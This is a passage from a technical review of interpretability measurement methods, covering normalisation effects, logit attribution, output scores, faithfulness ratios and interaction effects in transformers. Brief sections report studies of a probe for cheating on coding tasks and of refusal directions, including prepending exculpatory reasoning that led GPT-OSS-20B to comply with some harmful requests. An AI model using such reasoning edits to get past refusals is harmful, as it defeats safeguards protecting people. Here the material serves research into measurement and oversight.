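The set with the largest effect on the probe also had the largest effect on the answer. The shared and gradient-only sets had almost the same effect on the probe, but the shared set flipped more than twice as many answers. As with the lens, the probe's response gives some information about the model's behaviour, but the size of the response does not reliably measure the change in behaviour. These results come from one layer of one model.

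In an auxiliary test, Tiwari and colleagues found that a probe can give different results for the same edit at the same layer and position. They removed 50 autoencoder features that supported the score of a probe for cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when they applied it to the autoencoder's approximation of the activation, but 2.1% when they applied it to the actual activation. The approximation preserved only 26% of the probe's original margin. The other 74% came from the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, which the edit did not change.

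### When an internal readout is the right measure

Output logits can't settle claims about what an activation contains. Sun and Kazakov wanted to know whether information about a tool call reaches a later position. Information can arrive there without affecting the agent's next action, so a probe at the unpatched position was the right way to test this.

For a similar reason, Mazaheri used a lens to test how long a patched value lasts. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at one token in layers 33 to 45 and looked for the donor's language in layers 46 to 51. A value inserted at layer 33 had disappeared by those layers. About half of the effect remained for patches at layer 36, and nearly all of it for patches at layer 39 and above. Because the residual stream carries an edit forward by default, the disappearance shows that later components cancelled or outweighed the edit. Mazaheri suspects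 that they recomputed the original language from the passage, but did not test this.

For Jiang's new probe, the readout should come from the edited activation itself, because the question is whether the deletion removed the information from that activation. Retraining the probe after the edit makes the check useful, since the algebra guarantees that the old probe will fail, whereas the new probe's success depends on what the edit left behind.

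## How normalisation changes a component's measured effect

Measuring an intervention's effect on the output logits usually avoids the problems of measuring it at the edited activation, but the logits are computed after the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing one component changes that size, and therefore how much every other component contributes to the logits.

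### One denominator for every component

Root-mean-square normalisation, the kind that Llama models use, turns a stream x of n numbers into

norm(x)_i = g_i × x_i / S, where S = √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n + ε)

Here g_i is the learned scale for coordinate i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2's layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but this can be done separately for each component's write, so only the division by S makes one component's contribution depend on the others.

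As an example, one component writes the 3 and another writes the 4 in a stream of two numbers, (3, 4). With both learned scales set to 1 and ε ignored, S = √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and the normalised stream is about (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher deletes the component that wrote the 4, the stream becomes (3, 0), S falls to about 2.12, and the normalised stream becomes about (1.41, 0). The first normalised coordinate rises by two-thirds, although the component that wrote the 3 has not changed.

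A deletion can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the 4 was the sum of an 8 from one component and a −4 from another. Deleting the −4 turns the stream into (3, 8), which raises S to 6.04 and lowers the normalised first coordinate to 0.50. In general, deleting a write c from a stream x shrinks S if c·x is more than half of c·c. A component always meets this condition if nothing else writes in its direction, but it may not if it opposes the rest of the stream.

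Most models also normalise the residual stream before every attention block and MLP, so the same rescaling happens there. It changes the input to later components, which may then produce different outputs. After the last layer, no attention blocks or MLPs remain, so the rescaling affects the logits directly.

### When a deletion hides its own effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the simplest case, a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. Let L be the logit of the correct token, d the head's direct effect on it, and S and S′ the denominators before and after the deletion. If the replacement value contributes nothing to the logit, then

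new logit = (S / S′) × (L − d)

Suppose a token's logit L is 10, measured relative to the average logit, and a component directly contributes d = 0.5 of it. If the normalisation scale stayed fixed, removing the component would lower the logit to 9.5. But if the removal changes the scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls only to 9.69. The drop is then 0.31 instead of 0.5, and it looks as though another component has compensated for the missing 0.19.

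If deleting the head shrinks the denominator S by 5%, the new logit is 9.5 / 0.95 = 10, the same as before, and the head appears to have no effect. The head supplied 5% of both the logit and the denominator, so the two losses cancel. A head that supplies a larger share of the denominator than of the logit will seem to lower the correct token's logit, even though its direct effect is positive. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit in this way. They report that zeroing a head in that layer shrinks the denominator by about 5%, so the figure used here is realistic.

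The size of this distortion depends on the metric. The hidden part of the drop is (S/S′ − 1) × (L − d), which grows with the quantity being measured. With a logit difference of 3.5 in place of the logit of 10, the same ratio of 1.02 hides only 0.06 of the 0.5 drop. The final rescaling multiplies both logits by the same positive number, so it can change the size of the logit difference between Mary and John but can't by itself change its sign.

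### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component adds to an answer. It takes the component's write c, applies the final normalisation's learned scale and denominator, and projects the result onto an answer direction u:

attribution = u · (g × c) / S

Here g × c multiplies each coordinate of c by its own learned scale. For the sentence about Mary and John, u is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". With layer normalisation, the mean of c must also be subtracted from c. Because S is the same for all components, their attributions add up to the logit difference, apart from constant terms.

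Attributions from two runs can be compared using either the original run's denominator for both or each run's own. In the two-number example, the component that wrote the 3 has an attribution of 0.85 along the first coordinate in the original run. After the deletion, its attribution is still 0.85 with the original denominator but 1.41 with the new one. Only the original denominator guarantees that a component whose write hasn't changed keeps the same attribution. Rushing and Nanda use the original denominator throughout, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses each run's own.

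Even with the right denominator, a problem remains when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. In the earlier example of direct and total effects, one head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a later head reads the first head's output and subtracts 0.7. Attribution assigns them +1.0 and −0.7, but deleting the first head lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, because the later head then has nothing to erase.

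If the two heads write the same values but the later head responds to some third component instead, the attributions are still +1.0 and −0.7, but deleting the first head now lowers the total by the full 1.0. Attribution is the same in both cases because it measures only what each head wrote in one run, not what caused the head to write it.

Dao and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used a small transformer to argue that attribution can mislead when later heads erase what earlier heads wrote. An early head can write a large value for other components to use, and a later head can clear it before the output. Attribution then shows one head strongly raising an answer's logit and the other strongly lowering it, even though together they barely change it.

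Rushing and Nanda later traced part of this erasure to small sets of MLP neurons, but the sets changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens where compensation was strongest and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron was on more than 16% of the lists, so a researcher can't correct the attributions by excluding a fixed set of neurons.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) warn in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that attribution becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. They argue that this is why earlier studies, which relied on attribution, found compensating components only in late layers.

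Gong and colleagues tested attribution as a way to find backup heads, which partly replace name movers that have been deleted. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much each one's attribution rose when they deleted the three main name movers. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.1% for their own method. This comparison favours attribution, because Wang and colleagues had characterised the backups by their direct effects.

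Attribution did less well at picking a set of heads that plays the backups' role. Its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which lowers the correct name's logit. When the name movers are removed, such heads push less against the name, and this weaker opposition shows up as a gain in attribution. Gong and colleagues also deleted each method's top eight heads along with the name movers, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from deleting the documented backups. The gap was 1.33 for attribution and 0.99 for their method.

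### What freezing the scale does

To remove the effect of rescaling, a researcher can reuse S from the original run in the edited run. In the two-number example, deleting the 4 with S frozen at 3.54 gives (0.85, 0), so the first coordinate does not change.

Freezing the final normalisation doesn't stop later components from responding to the deletion. In the erasure example, the later head still has nothing to erase, and the logit difference still falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Earlier normalisations can also still rescale the inputs of later heads and MLPs, so a researcher who wants to exclude that effect has to freeze those normalisations too.

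Freezing also puts the model in a state it never reaches without intervention. Before the learned scale is applied, a normalised vector always has a root mean square of 1 (ignoring ε), but the frozen vector (0.85, 0) has a root mean square of about 0.6. If the frozen normalisation comes before an MLP, the MLP receives an input of a size that never occurred in training.

When researchers delete a component and let the normalisation scale change, they measure what the model actually does after the deletion. Freezing the scale at its original value excludes the effect of rescaling. The frozen version is therefore better for testing whether another component compensated, because rescaling can raise a component's contribution even when the component itself hasn't changed.

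### How much apparent self-repair is rescaling?

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the deleted head's direct effect. If deleting a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Pythia models make it possible to isolate the effect of normalisation because the attention block and the MLP in each layer run in parallel. No later attention head or MLP receives the output of a head in the last layer, so any self-repair must come from the final normalisation.

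They examined one such head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation shrank the normalisation denominator on 90.7% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.8% and zero ablation on all of them. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, and the choice of tokens also exaggerates the effect. When a head strongly boosts the correct token, other components probably do too, so the head's output tends to align with the residual stream, and deleting it reduces the stream's norm more.

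Across several models, they estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a deleted head's direct effect. They subtracted the changes in later heads' and MLPs' direct effects from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then divided this by the deleted head's direct effect on each token, again using only the top 2% of tokens, and clipped each result to between 0% and 100%.

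The clipping matters because the unclipped values vary widely. Three tokens with values of −40%, 10% and 400% average 123% before clipping and 37% after. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as an indication that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. They sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the direct effect. If self-repair restores 50% of a head's direct effect and rescaling restores 30%, rescaling accounts for 60% of the self-repair.

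They recommended either avoiding zero ablation, which disturbed the normalisation's denominator most, or freezing the normalisation during the ablation. Their result supports the objection that some apparent compensation is only rescaling. It doesn't show that all of it is, and they also found changes in later heads and MLPs.

#### Freezing every normalisation in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain their backup heads. They measured how much ablating a head changed the output, first in the intact model and then after removing the name movers. If a head's effect grew, they treated it as a candidate backup.

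Rescaling could produce such growth even if a head does nothing new. The score uses the squared change in the logits, so if removing the name movers made every other contribution 5% larger, the score of a head that already had an effect would rise by about 10%.

To exclude this, they recorded the denominator of every layer normalisation in the intact model and reused it in the ablated runs. They first confirmed that reusing the recorded values in an otherwise unedited run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. With the denominators frozen, the method's detection score (the chance that a documented backup outranks another candidate head) rose from 0.941 to 0.983. With 8 documented backups and 133 other candidates, there are 1,064 pairs, and the number in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18. Freezing the subtracted mean as well gave a score of 0.978.

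Rescaling accounts for only part of the backup heads' growth. With the normalisation scale frozen, they kept 81% of that growth (0.062 out of 0.076), while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. If the backups' growth had come from rescaling, freezing the scale would have made them harder to find, but it widened the gap between the two groups. The backups did lose 19% of their growth, so the unfrozen measurement overstated how much they took over.

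The 19% is the loss of growth in eight heads on one task, so it isn't a new estimate of Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is the share of a deleted head's direct effect that rescaling restored on ordinary text.

Gong and colleagues' attribution results are also evidence against a pure rescaling account. Removing the name movers changed the 133 other heads' total contribution to the logit difference from −0.77 to +0.39. Multiplying every contribution by the same positive number can't change the sign of their total.

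#### Measuring the scale after a swap

Ahmad and colleagues applied the same reasoning about signs to larger models that judged statements true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two neurons that carry much of this judgement with the values from a matching statement of the opposite truth value, or with values further in the same direction. Some later neurons that had opposed the judgement then began to support it.

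One experiment tested whether rescaling could explain why later neurons' contributions changed after an edit. It used 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. If the edit changed only the denominator of the final normalisation, from S to S′, every later neuron's contribution would be multiplied by S/S′.

In Qwen, for example, one neuron's contribution on true statements rose from −2.86 before the edit to +4.08 after its strongest version, a change of 6.94. The ratio S/S′ was 0.890, so rescaling alone would have moved the contribution to about −2.55. That accounts for 0.315 of the change, or 4.5%, the largest share in any of the 12 reported comparisons. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the measured change.

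This is strong evidence against the objection for the swaps Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they didn't test deletions. In the two-number example, replacing the 4 with −4 gives (3, −4), which has the same S as before, so the first coordinate doesn't change. Replacing it with −12 raises S to 8.75 and lowers the first coordinate to 0.34. Setting the 4 to zero, however, shrinks S and raises the first coordinate. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their result doesn't carry over to deletions, which they say still need a frozen-scale control.

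Their bound also covers only the final denominator. It doesn't separate out any rescaling of the inputs to components between the edited neurons and the output. Gong and colleagues excluded this rescaling by freezing every normalisation in the model.

### Normalisation after the block

In OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two families of open models, each attention block or MLP reads the raw residual stream, and the model normalises the block's output before adding it to the stream. A head's contribution to the stream therefore differs from its output after the projection.

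Suppose one head in a block produces (3, 0) and another produces (0, 4). The block's output is (3, 4), which the model normalises to (0.85, 1.13) before adding it to the stream. A researcher who skips the normalisation will credit the first head with 3 instead of 0.85, about 3.5 times its actual contribution.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this error in a search for the components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that write a "refusal direction", which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The analysis projected the embedding and the writes of every head and MLP onto this direction, summed the projections and divided the total by the residual stream's actual value along the direction. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05.

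The program's check did not catch this because it required only that the ratio be at least 0.90, which detects missing contributions but not inflated ones. Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with a two-sided check that accepts ratios from 0.90 to 1.10. The one-sided check had caused no problems on Llama and Qwen models because they add each block's output without normalising it, which gives a ratio of about 1 without any correction.

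The correction multiplies each head's contribution by the block's learned scale and divides it by the root mean square of the whole block's output. With the same correction for the MLPs, the ratio became 0.9999. Each block has its own denominator, so dividing all the original figures by 3.05 would not have worked. For instance, the MLPs' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384, which means the uncorrected figures had also understated the MLPs' effect relative to the heads'.

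The error affected only this breakdown into components, not patching experiments on the same model, because those run the model itself, including its normalisations. But deleting a component from such a model can rescale the others inside the block. If a researcher deletes the head that produces (0, 4), the other head's contribution rises from 0.85 to 1.41 before it reaches the stream. Freezing the final normalisation can't prevent this, so the researcher would have to freeze the block's denominator as well.

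Individual heads' shares can also be wrong even when the ratio is near 1, because errors can cancel, as in the earlier example of slicing an attention block's output after the projection.

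## How the output score changes the result

GPT-2 small produces 50,257 logits at each position, so a researcher who has made a sound edit still has to turn the logits into a single number. In the earlier example with Mary and John, patching one head gave a recovery of 0.6 by logit difference. Other common scores give the same patch a different recovery. If no other token has a noticeable probability, a logit difference of d gives "Mary" a probability of

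p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the recoveries are:

| Score | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.029 | 0.668 | 0.971 | 0.68 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −3.53 | −0.40 | −0.03 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The scores disagree because the same change in the logits counts for more at some starting points than at others. Suppose an edit lowers the logit difference by 2:

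| Logit difference | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 | None |
| 1 to −1 | 0.462 | 1.00 | Right to wrong |
| −4 to −6 | 0.016 | 1.98 | None |

The probability of the correct name barely changes when the model is nearly certain of either name. Its log-probability barely changes only when the model is nearly certain of the correct name. Accuracy changes only if the edit changes the sign of the logit difference.

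The choice of output score affects which components a search finds. Zhang and Nanda argue that searches using probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In the patching example, suppose restoring a head lowers the logit difference from −3.5 to −4.5. The recovery is −0.14 by logit difference but only −0.02 by probability, because the probability of "Mary" was already just 0.029 and could not fall much further.

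The score can also change where an effect seems to be. In factual-recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the effect of patching MLPs at the last token of the subject's name by the effect at other tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last subject token had the larger effect only when measured by probability.

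Accuracy is the least suitable score for finding individual components. Suppose three heads each add 1.5 to a logit difference of 3.5, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. Deleting any one head leaves a difference of 2, and deleting any two leaves 0.5, so the answer stays right until all three are gone. A search that deleted one head at a time and scored accuracy would find none of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper on patching parts of activations, treats logit difference as a better measure of a patch's success than the share of flipped answers. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour continuous scores for exploration, but they think accuracy can suit a later confirmatory test, which may only need to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

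### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference doesn't change when something raises or lowers both answers' logits equally. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.4, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.5 combined. A head that promotes names in general might add the same amount to both names' logits, enough to double their odds against all other tokens. The probability of "Mary" then rises to 0.53, but the logit difference stays the same. The log-probability of "Mary" also rises, but that increase alone can't distinguish this head from one that promotes only "Mary".

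Reporting the log-probability of each answer separately resolves the ambiguity. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both log-probabilities along with the logit difference. Subtracting one log-probability from the other also gives the logit difference, because the softmax denominator cancels.

An edit can also reverse the order of two answers while making the model unlikely to give either. *Test, then Route* (2026), which patches models as they follow conditional rules, therefore counts a flip only if the two answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. Without this condition, a patch that left A at 0.01 and B at 0.02 could count as a successful switch to B.

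When a question has more than two options, researchers have to decide what to compare the right answer's logit with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares it with the average logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question, because a component may help by suppressing wrong options. If a patch lowers the logits of the three wrong options by 2 each and leaves the right option's logit unchanged, the right option still rises by 1.5 relative to the average.

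However, averaging the wrong options' logits can hide a single high one. If the right option has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have 6, 0 and 0, the right option is 3 above their average, but a wrong option still ranks first. The persona study also checks whether the right option ranks first. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares one confidence level with the average of nine others and also reports how often the top token changes.

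When an answer is longer than one token, researchers must also choose which of its tokens to score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores multi-token country names by their first token, which can't distinguish two names that begin with the same token. Huang instead adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

### Floors and ceilings

A score that is already at its lowest possible value cannot show further damage. Besides the copying task used to compare hooks, Huang tested GPT-2 small on 200 simple addition problems. It got none of them right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44 nats, which could still fall.

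The choice of output score matters when researchers use a second task to check whether a head is specific to the first. The five heads that Huang selected for copying had an average effect of about 0.27 nats on addition, compared with 0.41 on new copying prompts. If the score had been accuracy, ablating these heads could not have lowered it on addition, and they would have looked more specific to copying than they were.

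On copying, the intact model's accuracy was 99.5%. An edit that did enough damage could still lower it, but a moderate loss of confidence might not change any answers. Log-probability was informative here because the right word usually ranked first without being close to certain. Its average log-probability was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. If the model had given the right word a probability of 99.8%, log-probability would have been nearly as insensitive as accuracy, as in the first row of the table of falls. Huang's near-ceiling result did not recur on DistilGPT2, which got 90.0% of the copying prompts right, although its accuracy on addition was again at the floor.

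#### Saturation or a broken patch?

An effective intervention can appear to fail if the output score has no room to change. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests that differed in whether they crossed a moral boundary, then measured how far the model's state moved along a refusal direction. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the patch produced a clear shift of −0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts varied in sign across requests, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

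To check whether the patch was at fault, Reblitz-Richardson looked at a second outcome it should affect, the model's moral judgement of the request. The patch moved this judgement consistently, with an interval that excluded zero. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the patch worked and that refusal was saturated, since Llama had already refused 83% to 100% of the boundary-crossing requests before the patch.

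The second outcome is good evidence that the patch transferred something, but it doesn't establish saturation on its own. A score near a ceiling, such as a probability of 0.998, would normally change only slightly, not by large amounts in both directions. The variation grew with the severity of the requests, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's explanation, but the depth of the patch may also have contributed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content, patches at layers 8, 12 and 14 shifted Llama's refusal consistently, while a patch at layer 16 did not.

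Comparisons between two interventions are also unreliable if only one of them has room to change the output. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson edited the beginning of the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Incriminating reasoning made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but exculpatory reasoning did not make it comply with any of the seven harmful ones. The asymmetry score was therefore 1.0, the maximum, with a bootstrap interval of zero width. This precision was spurious, because resampling seven identical outcomes can only reproduce them. If exculpatory reasoning had a true success rate of 30%, it would still fail in all seven attempts about 8% of the time.

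The model already refused the harmful requests without any edit, so Reblitz-Richardson tried exculpatory reasoning of increasing strength. The strongest version made the model comply with six of ten requests, and with five of ten in a repeat. A continuous score, read from the refusal direction, also moved steadily towards compliance, but about one in five random directions moved as far. This score had room to change, but the change was not specific to refusal, so Reblitz-Richardson relied on the change in behaviour.

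### Averaging before or after dividing

Recovery and faithfulness scores are ratios, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. The order of averaging and dividing can therefore change the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and a circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives

(3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.89

while averaging the two ratios gives

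(3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (0.75 + 2) / 2 = 1.375

The circuit scores below the full model by the first calculation and above it by the second. The ratio of means is a weighted average of the same two ratios, with the full model's logit differences, 4 and 0.5, as the weights, so it gives most weight to prompts where the model assigns the right name a much higher logit than the wrong one. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, including those where the two logits are nearly the same.

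In the best-known example, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the indirect object circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had obtained their figure of 87% by dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gave substantially higher percentages.

A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. An ordinary circuit output can produce such a score when the full model's difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero. For example, if the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The sign can also be misleading. If the full model prefers the wrong name by 0.5 and the circuit prefers the right one by 1, the score is −200%, although the circuit gave the better answer.

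Dividing the circuit's average difference by the full model's avoids the extreme values but still lets errors cancel. If the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 4 and the circuit's are 7 and 1, this method and averaging the per-prompt ratios both give 1, even though the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's scores varied widely, and concluded that it matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

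The score also depended on how they removed the rest of the model. It was lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt than when they used averages, and lower again when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. When they removed individual connections at the specified positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median score was well above 100%. The order of the two names in the prompt also systematically changed the score. The 87% therefore describes the circuit only under the procedure used to measure it.

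### Two meanings of faithfulness

Whether a faithfulness score above 100% is good depends on what faithfulness means. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that researchers use the word for two goals. Some want to find components that improve performance on a task, while others want a circuit that behaves like the full model and so includes the components that reduce performance.

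The benchmark starts from one ratio for both:

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the logit difference, and m_empty is its value when every component is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit scores 0, and a circuit without the heads that lower the logit for "Mary" scores 4.2. Then f is 1.2. Someone looking for helpful components would consider this better than 1, but someone trying to reproduce the model would consider it an error of 0.2.

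Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against k, the proportion of connections kept. They then use two measures:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk, and zero is best.

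Because CMD uses an absolute value, an overshoot at one circuit size cannot cancel a shortfall at another. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while circuits found by several search methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03.

CMD and CPR can favour different methods. Two methods were competitive with the strongest overall method on CMD but less competitive on CPR. One of them learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the model's output, so its objective doesn't reward leaving out components that hurt performance.

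### The choice of answer tokens

A logit difference also depends on which two tokens the researcher compares, because each pair has its own answer direction in the final residual stream. A head can write strongly along the "yes" minus "no" direction but barely along the "cat" minus "dog" direction.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured how much this matters in Pythia-410M. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, a mix of B's and C's, followed by 50 A's and an answer cue. They compared prompts with 150 B's to prompts with 50 and measured the change in the model's preference between two words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They called this change the count effect and searched for up to 12 attention heads that accounted for it.

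They scored each set of heads on removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when they zero the heads' outputs. Recovery measures how closely they reproduce the effect by replacing those outputs with averages from prompts with the other count, and it penalises overshooting.

Li and colleagues then repeated the measurement with other answer tokens. They either searched for new heads for each pair or kept the set they had found with "various" and "successful":

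| Answer tokens | New heads: removal / recovery | Fixed heads: removal / recovery | Overlap between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.812 / 0.846 | 0.772 / 0.810 | 0.61 |
| A / B | 0.861 / 0.884 | 0.704 / 0.741 | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 0.642 / 0.701 | 0.382 / 0.431 | 0.24 |

The overlap is the number of heads that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. If each set had six heads, an overlap of 0.61 would mean they shared four or five, and 0.39 would mean they shared three or four.

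For "yes" and "no", the fixed heads did almost as well as the new ones. For "A" and "B", the fixed heads removed 70% of the effect, compared with 86% for the new ones, and most of the heads across the two sets appeared in only one of them. A researcher who used only "A" and "B" would have reported a strong result with a different list of heads. Part of the gap between 70% and 86% may be due to the number of heads, since Li and colleagues did not require the fixed and new sets to be the same size. "A" and "B" are also a special case because they appear as symbols in the prompts.

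Even for "cat" and "dog", the fixed heads reached 38% removal, far above the 5% to 8% for random heads from the same layers across the answer pairs. So the fixed set has some influence beyond its original tokens. In a larger test with 256 pairs of tokens and four ways of ordering the symbols, fixed sets reached both 85% removal and 70% recovery in only 6.0% of cases. That combined threshold is demanding, and the fixed set's averages for all three pairs in the table would also fall short of it.

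These experiments cannot show whether the shared heads process the counts or help write the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in a test on written reports, where the symbolic prompts and the reports both used "yes" and "no".

### Different scores for different questions

The scores may disagree because they measure different things, each of them legitimate. Mueller and colleagues take this view of their two measures, and Miller and colleagues extend it to the question of which connections belong to a circuit. In a tiny transformer built to run a known program, one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same in every prompt. Resampling the connection's value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the information. It is correct to include the connection in the circuit under zero ablation and to exclude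 it under resampling.

Two scores can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. A head can matter for the choice between "Mary" and "John" without affecting whether the model produces a name at all. But if accuracy is already 0% before an ablation, it can't fall any further, so it can't show whether the ablation did damage. A result that holds for only one pair of answer tokens also doesn't support a general claim such as "these heads count the symbols". And if researchers choose a score after seeing the results, they can pick the question that suits their circuit.

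A paper therefore has to name the answer tokens and say how it scores longer answers and multiple alternatives. It should give the score's values before the edit, which show how far the score could have moved. It should also give the total probability of the candidate answers after the edit. If it reports a ratio, it should state whether it averages before or after dividing, how it treats prompts with a denominator near zero, and how widely the results vary between prompts. If it claims that a circuit is faithful, it also needs to say whether the circuit is supposed to perform the task well or to reproduce the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

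## When the rest of the network changes the measured effect

A component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so it can have several correct effect sizes even when the edit, the readout and the score are all sound.

Suppose two components, a and b, both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is y = a + b + 2ab. Restoring a in the corrupted run, where b = 0, raises y by 1, from 0 to 1. Removing a from the clean run, where b = 1, lowers y by 3, from 4 to 1. If the output is y = max(a, b) instead, restoring a still raises y by 1, but removing it has no effect because b alone keeps the maximum at 1.

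### Interaction effects

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* names these quantities. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the rest of the network is in state r and the component is in state m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. In a transformer, "the rest" means everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, including the residual stream running past it and the other heads in its layer.

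- The pure indirect effect, which denoising measures, is PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).
- The natural indirect effect, which noising measures, is NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).
- The interaction effect is INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

The two examples, with b as the rest of the network and a as the component, work out as follows:

| | a + b + 2ab | max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
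| Y(0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| PIE | 1 | 1 |
| NIE | 3 | 0 |
| INT | 2 | −1 |

The NIE is the clean output minus the patched output, so if patching lowers the output by 3, the NIE is +3. But when Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001, he used it for what this paper calls the PIE.

The paper's central equation, NIE = PIE + INT, holds for any model because it follows from the definitions. Y(0, 1) and Y(0, 0) cancel when PIE and INT are added. In the first example, the clean and corrupted outputs differ by 4. Restoring a alone recovers 1, restoring b alone recovers 1, and the remaining 2 appears only when both are restored.

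The paper also shows what determines the size of the interaction. A component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final score is a function of the sum. If the change of prompt moves the component's output by δ_M and the rest of the stream by δ_B, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the first example both changes are 1 and the second derivative of 2ab with respect to a and b is 2, which gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction is zero if the component's output doesn't change, if the rest of the stream doesn't change, or if their effects on the score simply add up.

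The paper describes the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component. That is accurate about paths, but the PIE still depends on the rest of the network's values in the corrupted run. For example, if y = ab and b is zero in the corrupted run, the PIE of a is zero, even though the clean output depends completely on a.

#### How much the two rankings differ

The researchers measured both effects for every attention head in several models and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the two prompts differed by one word. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three different names. With three names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15, so one could infer little about which heads denoising would identify as important from those found by noising.

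Each method also misses certain heads on the three-name prompts. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, name mover 9.9 had the largest PIE of any head, 2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 left an NIE of only 0.294, which ranked 12th. As in the max example, removing the head has little effect while the rest of the network has clean input.

The heads that detect the repeated name follow the opposite pattern. Nine of them (the duplicate token heads and two supporting types, induction heads and previous token heads) rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect because, as with y = ab, the components it works with are not in their clean state.

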